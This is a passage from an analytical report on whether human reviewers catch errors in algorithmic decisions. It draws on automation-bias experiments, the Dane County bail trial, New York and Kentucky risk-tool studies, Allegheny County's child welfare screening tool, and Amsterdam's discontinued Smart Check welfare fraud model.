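*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford University analysis that offers a reason for these mixed results. The analysis found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to make the effort. Suppose a fraud model flags a claimant, with the explanation that she changed her address and bank account in the same month. The official can read this in seconds, but finding out whether the change was innocent means opening the file and perhaps phoning the claimant, which is the work the official would have done without the explanation.

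Another kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that this could help a person understand an automated decision about her. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), however, reports a study in which eight sitting American state judges thought aloud while using a pretrial risk tool with explanations of this type. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges are too few to show how common this reaction is, but the study suggests that an explanation written for the person affected may not help the official.

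The West Point experiment described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still under test, labels that work something like a confidence score. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while members of the public changed theirs about equally often with either (11.7% and 11.4%). The label influenced the cadets but could not help them, because the researchers had chosen at random which advice was right, and advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others. In an office, the effect of such a label would depend on whether it was true.

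Green considers it promising to ask people to decide before they see the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Those who form a view first tend to use the advice more appropriately and can decide more accurately. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues published a test of this idea with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the system's suggestion, others had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

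There is no good average estimate of how much errors in public offices would fall if reviewers decided before seeing the advice. In the West Point experiment everyone answered before the advice arrived, and members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in nearly a fifth of the trials with wrong advice. Many errors therefore remain when people decide first, at least when they are unsure of their own answer. The experiment can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice first, because no group did.

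### Habit, pressure and rare errors

Experiments usually last minutes, but an official may use the same model for years. Spatola, a social psychologist, writes that in his research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it supports the direction of the finding but is not enough to estimate how quickly vigilance declines.

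A system's record of accuracy can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The earlier calculation of errors remaining after human review treated the share of errors a reviewer corrects as fixed, but that share may fall as the model improves, because she has fewer reasons to check. About half the AI advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, whereas a reviewer whose model is wrong once in 20 or 100 cases may have stopped checking by the time an error appears.

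The workload was also light. The cadets looked at ten planes and the recruiters and bankers at 12 pairs of applicants, far fewer than 200 fraud flags a day. The stakes were low too. The professionals earned about €4 to €6 from their choices, the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and no applicant lost a home or an income. High stakes might make an official more careful, but they might also make her reluctant to overrule the model in case it turns out to be right.

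Organisations also put pressure on reviewers. Spatola argues that when managers set productivity targets and approve of staff who work quickly, it becomes rational to go along with the system. If checking a file takes 20 minutes and nobody ever discovers missed errors, a careful official loses time and gains nothing at work. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment spoke of putting their employer first, but they had no manager to please, so the experiment could not measure how much this pressure matters.

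These omissions probably make laboratory reviewers look more vigilant than overworked officials. Another omission has the opposite effect, because the recruiters and bankers saw only six facts about each applicant and could not ask questions, although in the interviews they said their strength was judging each case individually. A real official may be able to open the file, phone the claimant or consult a colleague who knows the family. The experiments show how people perform when they have roughly the same information as the model, which is when a human reviewer has least to add.

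Most of these designs also test only whether people accept a bad suggestion. In the West Point experiment, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not study the other half of automation bias, in which people miss problems that a system fails to flag.

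## Trials and records from courts and child welfare offices

Judges and child welfare workers use risk scores in decisions that can take away people's liberty or their children. Studying these decisions avoids the artificial tasks and low stakes of laboratory experiments, but researchers rarely know which decision was right. The most careful attempt to work around this problem is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

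### A bail trial in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, an official holds a short hearing and decides on what terms the person can go free until the case is over. With a signature bond, the arrestee signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, he has to deposit money first. The Public Safety Assessment, the tool being tested, uses his age and criminal record to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that he will miss court and the risk that he will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the official can ignore the recommendation.

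*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the last digit was even, staff gave the judge a printout of the algorithm's scores and recommendation. If it was odd, staff calculated the scores but did not show them to the judge. In both groups the judge had the police officer's sworn account, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the arrestee's job, family or record.

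*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports that a single judge held the hearings. However, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report for the county, refers to several "Commissioners", the local title for these officials. Either way, the trial shows how one person, or at most a few people, responded to a score.

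*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
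| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the tool's recommendations overrode them in about 25% of cases. The Harvard Gazette puts the figure at 30%, but that is how often judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations when the judges had not seen them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, seems to make a similar mistake when it reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time.

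The judge agreed with the tool in 75% of cases when shown its score, but the two would have agreed in 70% of cases anyway. Showing the score raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. An agency that counts how often its staff follow a model might therefore overestimate the model's influence.

PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond and the defence for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the score. Perhaps the extra agreement came mostly from cases like this, though the trial did not record how sure the judge was.

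The judge also moved towards the tool's recommendations in both directions, towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others, and the shifts roughly cancelled out. The share of arrestees who had to pay cash bail was 25% without the score and 26% with it. If the score had an effect, it was mainly on who had to pay.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

A judge can make two kinds of mistake in these hearings. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, which appears in the court's records. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Nobody can count false positives, because the records don't show what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is called the selective labels problem. But if researchers decide at random in which cases the judge sees the score, they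 can still work out how much showing it changes the number of false positives.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published from an early version of the data show how this works.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so no record of what a signature bond would have led to | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

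1. The case numbers split the arrestees at random, so the share who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups.
2. In each group, that share is made up of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime, whom the researchers can count, and people who had to pay cash bail unnecessarily, whom they cannot.
3. The first part was 0.7 points larger in the group where the judge saw the score. As the totals should be equal, the second part must have been about 0.7 points smaller.
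4. False negatives were also 1.1 points lower in that group. Altogether, the judge made just under two fewer errors per hundred cases when she or he saw the score.

A gap that small could easily arise by chance in a trial of this size, since its standard error is nearly four points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and a more precise method, found that the score did not significantly change the judge's errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed hearings.

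A simpler version of the calculation may suit an agency better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary by a researcher at Google DeepMind, shows that the comparison needs only two figures for each group, which many agencies already have. One is the share of people the official accepted, and the other is the share of all cases in which the official accepted someone and it went badly. If a false positive costs w times as much as a false negative, the change in total cost is

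(1 + w) × (change in false negatives) − w × (change in the share accepted)

The method assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. Lawyers for both sides also received the score, so some arrestees probably heard about it from their own lawyer, but this is unlikely to have changed whether they committed a crime. A more serious problem is that the judge may have learned from the printouts and applied the same reasoning in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case, partly to limit such spillover.

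### The score without the judge

The tool never decided a case by itself in Dane County. But staff had calculated its recommendation for every case, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the judge had always followed it.

If the judge chose a signature bond, the records show what the arrestee did next, and so whether the tool's recommendation was right. If the judge imposed cash bail and the tool recommended it, both were right or both were wrong, so the case does not affect the difference between their error rates. The only uncertain cases are those in which the judge imposed cash bail against the tool's recommendation, which made up 9.4% of the group in which the judge did not see the score. The researchers first assume that all these people would have committed a crime on a signature bond, and then that none would. In that group alone, this gives a range about 19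 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates, and combining the two groups narrows it.

This was enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The gap was particularly large for non-white arrestees. For violent crime, the tool would also have made more errors overall. If the judge had always followed the tool, the share of people paying cash bail would have risen from about 25% to about 36%.

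Whether that is worse depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a crime that bail might have prevented. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with values from one hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong signature bond. With missed hearings as the outcome, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the results were inconclusive, and the tool did not do clearly better at any value.

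That does not show that the judge was better at recognising dangerous people. Only about 6% of arrestees committed a violent crime while awaiting trial. By this measure, a rule that gave everybody a signature bond would be wrong in roughly 6% of cases, far less often than a judge who imposes cash bail on a quarter of arrestees. More lenient systems score better on this measure, and the tool was harsher than the judge. James Greiner, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to be set too harshly. He and his colleague Kosuke Imai think recalibrating it would fix this.

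The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same cases. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the data the tool uses, and asked for a decision with reasons. It was also harsher than the judge and imposed more unnecessary cash bail in every group they examined. In the journal version of the paper, published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues still conclude that replacing the judge with a language model gives worse results.

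This finding is about an old model that, unlike the judge, did not see the police officer's account or hear from the lawyers. Newer models are much more capable, and one that could read the whole file might do better. Testing one would not require another trial, because the method needs only the new model's answer for each old case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the score would help the judge. With new crime as the outcome, they found that the judge should see the score only if the arrestee had high scores for both missed hearings and new crime, plus the violence flag. Following this rule would reduce errors by only about one per hundred cases.

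### Why the outcomes stayed the same

These analyses used interim data. Danser and colleagues report on the whole trial, including arrestees' outcomes over the following two years. They also found that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Of arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 58% received a signature bond when officials did not see the score and 45% when they did. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less, which 19% received without the score and 30% with it.

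The trial found no significant difference in new crimes, which arrestees committed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Nor did it find one in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The county had considered the tool partly because it was worried about racial disparities, so the result must have been disappointing, though the trial found no harm.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guess. The tool did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, since arrestees with high and low scores for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. Bail also seemed to have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay a small cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the official decided.

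If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could not have improved matters much. The accuracy measure that Ben-Michael and colleagues use would also be weaker, because they count cash bail as correct if the arrestee would have missed his hearing on a signature bond, even if he would also have missed it after paying bail. In Dane County, a more accurate prediction could therefore often have led to a "correct" decision that prevented nothing. They acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

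### New York's judges against an algorithm

A well-known study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about algorithms. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided who should await trial in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, which is also what the model predicted.

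To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and that some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can have the model choose the ten riskiest and treat them as jailed. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judge, and the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court without having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

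Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in these simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, where "crime" mostly means missed hearings. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no change in crime. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The model did better largely because the judges were inconsistent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants. Judges also paid too much attention to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and were too harsh on low-risk people who faced a serious one. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning consistently.

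The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would misbehave. An algorithm improved results if it replaced judges only in the kinds of cases where they made these mistakes. If it replaced them in every case, whether results improved depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

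The New York and Wisconsin findings are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a newer kind of model, trained on local cases, while Dane County used a simple points system that distinguished poorly between local arrestees. More importantly, the New York study replaced judges' decisions with the model's, while the Wisconsin trial only gave judges advice. The New York figures show how much better decisions could be if everybody followed the model. Nobody has tested how much of that gain would remain if judges could override it.

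### Who gains by overriding

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. In the 2023 version of their paper, they found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

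The researchers then searched the case reports for information the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. This information helped them predict the better judges' decisions but not the other judges' decisions, which suggests that the better judges were using it. They were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who lived outside the state, although living out of state does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

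This is the best evidence that an official can use facts missing from the data to correct a model. It also suggests that most officials with the same opportunity do not do so. The sample is small, but if the pattern is common, a court-wide average is a poor guide to any one judge, and a trial with one judge could come out either way depending on the judge.

In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges at first changed how they set bail, though the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

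The Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and judges had to give a reason to override it. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk level. A count of overrides would show only that judges were using their discretion, as the law intended. Albright had to compare defendants with the same score to find the racial disparity.

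Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that identifies low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice. Departures related to the offender's age, marital status and job tended to make sentences more lenient, but judges gave longer sentences to Black offenders. If judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been in prison, but there would have been slightly more reoffending. Some departures may reflect a reasonable view that young offenders deserve less punishment, which the tool was not built to assess, but that does not justify the departures related to race.

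Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from all this research that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the tools reduced both imprisonment and reoffending. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 21%. That is not a small change, but Viljoen and colleagues have little confidence in the estimate because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

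Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and note that in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. This is evidence against the fear that officials will gradually start obeying a machine. But judges are independent, lawyers argue both sides in front of them, and few managers can complain that they are slow. An employee who has to meet a daily target for handling fraud flags has none of these protections.

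### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seems to be the only place where researchers could observe officials receiving faulty scores in live cases and also knew which scores were faulty. Call screeners at the county's child protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the child will be removed from home. If the score is high enough, the county investigates by default, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.

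For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the inputs, so it showed screeners scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to screeners with recalculated ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

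This could have happened if the screeners had ignored the tool and relied on the call, because their decisions would then often have disagreed with a faulty score. But the researchers also found that staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were paying some attention to it. Most likely, screeners compared the score with what the caller said and what they could see in the county's records, and trusted it less when it didn't fit. They still missed some wrong scores. The study also counts a score as wrong only if the system miscalculated it, so it cannot show whether screeners would notice when a correctly calculated score was misleading about a family.

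*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed the staff. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, it was 9%. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

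The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical because the tool never decides by itself. That is true, but it applies to any estimate of what a reviewer adds. A harder problem is that a smaller racial gap is not necessarily better, since the gap would also shrink if screeners dropped reports about Black children who were in danger. The results on accuracy were more mixed than those on disparity, and they depend on how accuracy is measured. The study is therefore better evidence that staff changed the tool's effect than that they made the right decisions.

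### What case records leave out

The missing outcomes are mostly those of the people an agency treated harshly. D'Amour gives an example from his own work for a company that made small loans. The company found out whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer approved the loan, so its records showed the mistakes that cost it money but not those that harmed the applicants it wrongly turned away. Similarly, a benefits office that wrongly stops a payment will usually not learn of the mistake unless the claimant complains.

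Even a recorded outcome may be incomplete, as rearrests are, or partly caused by the agency itself. The Allegheny tool predicts removal from home, which depends on decisions that caseworkers and courts make after an investigation begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that records of missed hearings and broken parole conditions are more reliable than rearrests because they depend less on how many police officers are looking.

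Case files also seldom record everything the official considered, such as a defendant's remorse or manner. Sentencing judges may care about punishment or deterrence as well as risk, so a researcher who counts a long sentence for a low-risk offender as a mistake may be judging it by a different aim from the judge's. This was less of a problem in New York, where the law gave judges a narrow question to answer.

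Dane County could answer some of these questions only because staff withheld the score in half the cases, which cost little and left every decision to a person. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county did not wait for the final report, which came out four years later. Since the change, the county has had no group of current cases without the score, so its records can no longer show directly whether officials have come to rely on it more.

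## Amsterdam's welfare model, which passed its tests and failed in live use

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, far more thoroughly than some other governments test theirs. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never checked whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam looked for bias before launch, found some and corrected it, but the most serious problems appeared only when the city tried the model on live applications.

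### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, cited in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

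The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

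People would still make every decision. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, describes what would happen after the model flagged an application. One investigator would check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it and give advice, and an official in the income department would make the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to counter automation bias. This is much stronger than having one official approve 200 flags a day, but an applicant could still go through a needless home visit before the official made the correct decision.

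### Fifteen features and one threshold

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features of a case, so staff can see what raised or lowered the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

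*Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, says the Participation Council gave valuable input on the design. The council was a panel of citizens that included welfare recipients and their advocates. After it objected to variables such as year of birth, the city removed them. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

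The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Each was labeled by whether city staff had considered the case "investigation-worthy", a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. If staff had judged one group too harshly, the model would learn to do the same. The data also covered only people already under suspicion, so more than half of the cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

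As in the earlier base-rate example, this difference makes a flag on an ordinary applicant less likely to be right. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case deserved investigation in training data where half the cases did, the same score would mean only about a 9% chance among live applicants of whom 7% did. The 7% is a rough stand-in, because it counts everyone caseworkers flagged, rightly or wrongly.

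### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to define this. Lighthouse Reports compared four definitions, using the city's first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the table, a wrong flag is a flag on an application that did not deserve investigation.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
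|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people who did not deserve investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

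The city chose the false positive share because being investigated for no reason is harmful, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

No model can equalise all four measures if the groups differ in the share of people who deserve investigation, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by that percentage. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who did not deserve investigation would still have been more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts, with a false positive rate of 34% compared with 26%.

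Equalising the first two measures does not help either. The false positive share also equals the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so equalising those two would equalise the false positive share but not the false positive rate.

The arithmetic doesn't show, as Lighthouse Reports argues, that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If the model had flagged 450 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants instead of 530, and been wrong about 160 of them instead of 177, all four gaps would have narrowed. It would also have made fewer correct flags, 290 instead of about 354. The percentages of people who deserved investigation also depend on staff labels. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants too harshly, the true difference between the groups would be smaller, and so would the conflict between the measures.

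None of the four measures can establish whether a model is lawful. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, argues that metrics and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. Dutch equal-treatment law forbids a seemingly neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and its means are suitable and necessary. A court has to weigh this in context, including whether a less intrusive method would work. The Participation Council's complaint was close to that question, which no comparison of error rates could answer.

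### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined those it flagged. Nothing they found affected the applicants. Lighthouse Reports does not say whether the investigators knew that the model had flagged these applications. If they did, automation bias may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

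The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers' errors too, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

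To correct the bias against migrants, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much the model's error on particular cases counted during training.

1. The city divided the training cases by nationality, Western or non-Western, and by label, investigation-worthy or not.
2. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy Western cases and to non-Western cases that were not investigation-worthy. It gave less weight to the other two groups.
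3. It trained the model again on the weighted cases and compared the false positive shares again.

Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 Western cases and 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 500 investigation-worthy cases. A common formula divides the expected number by the actual one, so an investigation-worthy Western case gets a weight of 500/400, or 1.25, and a non-Western one gets 500/600, or about 0.83. After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy. A feature that mainly separates migrants from other people then does little to improve the model's predictions.

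Reweighting does not identify which labels were wrong. It compensates on average if staff had been too harsh on migrants, but it trains the model on a false pattern if the difference between the groups was real.

The correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

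But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and this gap had grown too, but the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still treat migrant women unfairly. The city had chosen its correction based on the bias it found in one set of applications. If it judged the corrected model on the same set, the improvement was weak evidence that the model would be fairer to new applicants.

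### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it began in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations.

The pilot led to more investigations, and the model's flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

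Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would fit training data in which half the cases deserved investigation. The city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Staff judgments may also have contributed, because a flag counted as wrong only if staff disagreed with it. The pilot showed the same bias against women and Dutch nationals that the city had earlier found among its caseworkers.

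The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 80 of 800. At a rate 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women. That gap of 18 has a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily produce it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be about 53 with a standard error of 19, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

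Investigators found individual mistakes by investigating flagged applications, and the city found the pattern by counting those mistakes for each group. These checks were much weaker for applications the model did not flag, since nobody investigated them unless an official referred them.

### The comparison the city lost

Before the pilot, the city could compare the model's errors with its caseworkers' errors. According to Lighthouse Reports, this became impossible once the model fully replaced the old screening, but the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. The process described in the register may explain the difference. Investigators checked the applications the model flagged and other staff processed the rest, so people did look at the applications, but apparently no caseworker screened each one independently of the model.

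The finding that flags were right about as often as before therefore rests on a comparison between different periods, and perhaps different sorts of applicants. The city could have compared caseworkers and the model on the same applications by having caseworkers screen every application without seeing the score, then investigating those that either one picked. This would have used up the time the model was supposed to save, but only for a few months. Dane County made a similar comparison by withholding the bail score in half its cases.

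A live pilot tests the model, the threshold, the applicants and the staff together. It can reveal a failure that tests on old cases miss, but without a comparison group it can't show which part failed. Amsterdam didn't need to know that to stop the pilot, because a serious doubt about fairness was enough. To expand the model's use, the city would have needed evidence that it did better than caseworkers.

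The published figures have limits. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, to the newsroom's knowledge. It requires some trust, though Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding, though the results were substantively the same. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, so they can't be used to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

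### Stopping, and going back

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reported improvement is hard to reconcile with the rise in investigations. Lighthouse Reports is probably more reliable on performance, because it published the totals behind its account. The two accounts differ less on discrimination, which mattered most to the decision, since neither suggests that the city could rule it out.

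In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because he could not be certain the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed to end the project on 17 April 2024, though Lighthouse Reports dates the final decision to that autumn. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

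The decision did not remove bias from the process, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Weeks before the pilot ended, the city's executive had told its audit office in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias. The executive also promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval.

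By March 2025, Bodaar was ruling out any further use of AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024 on preventing bias in benefit decisions, officials assured the council that a person always decides and a second person always checks. The draft refers to Smart Check only in a reminder to perhaps mention the analysis of the pilot.

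## Inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

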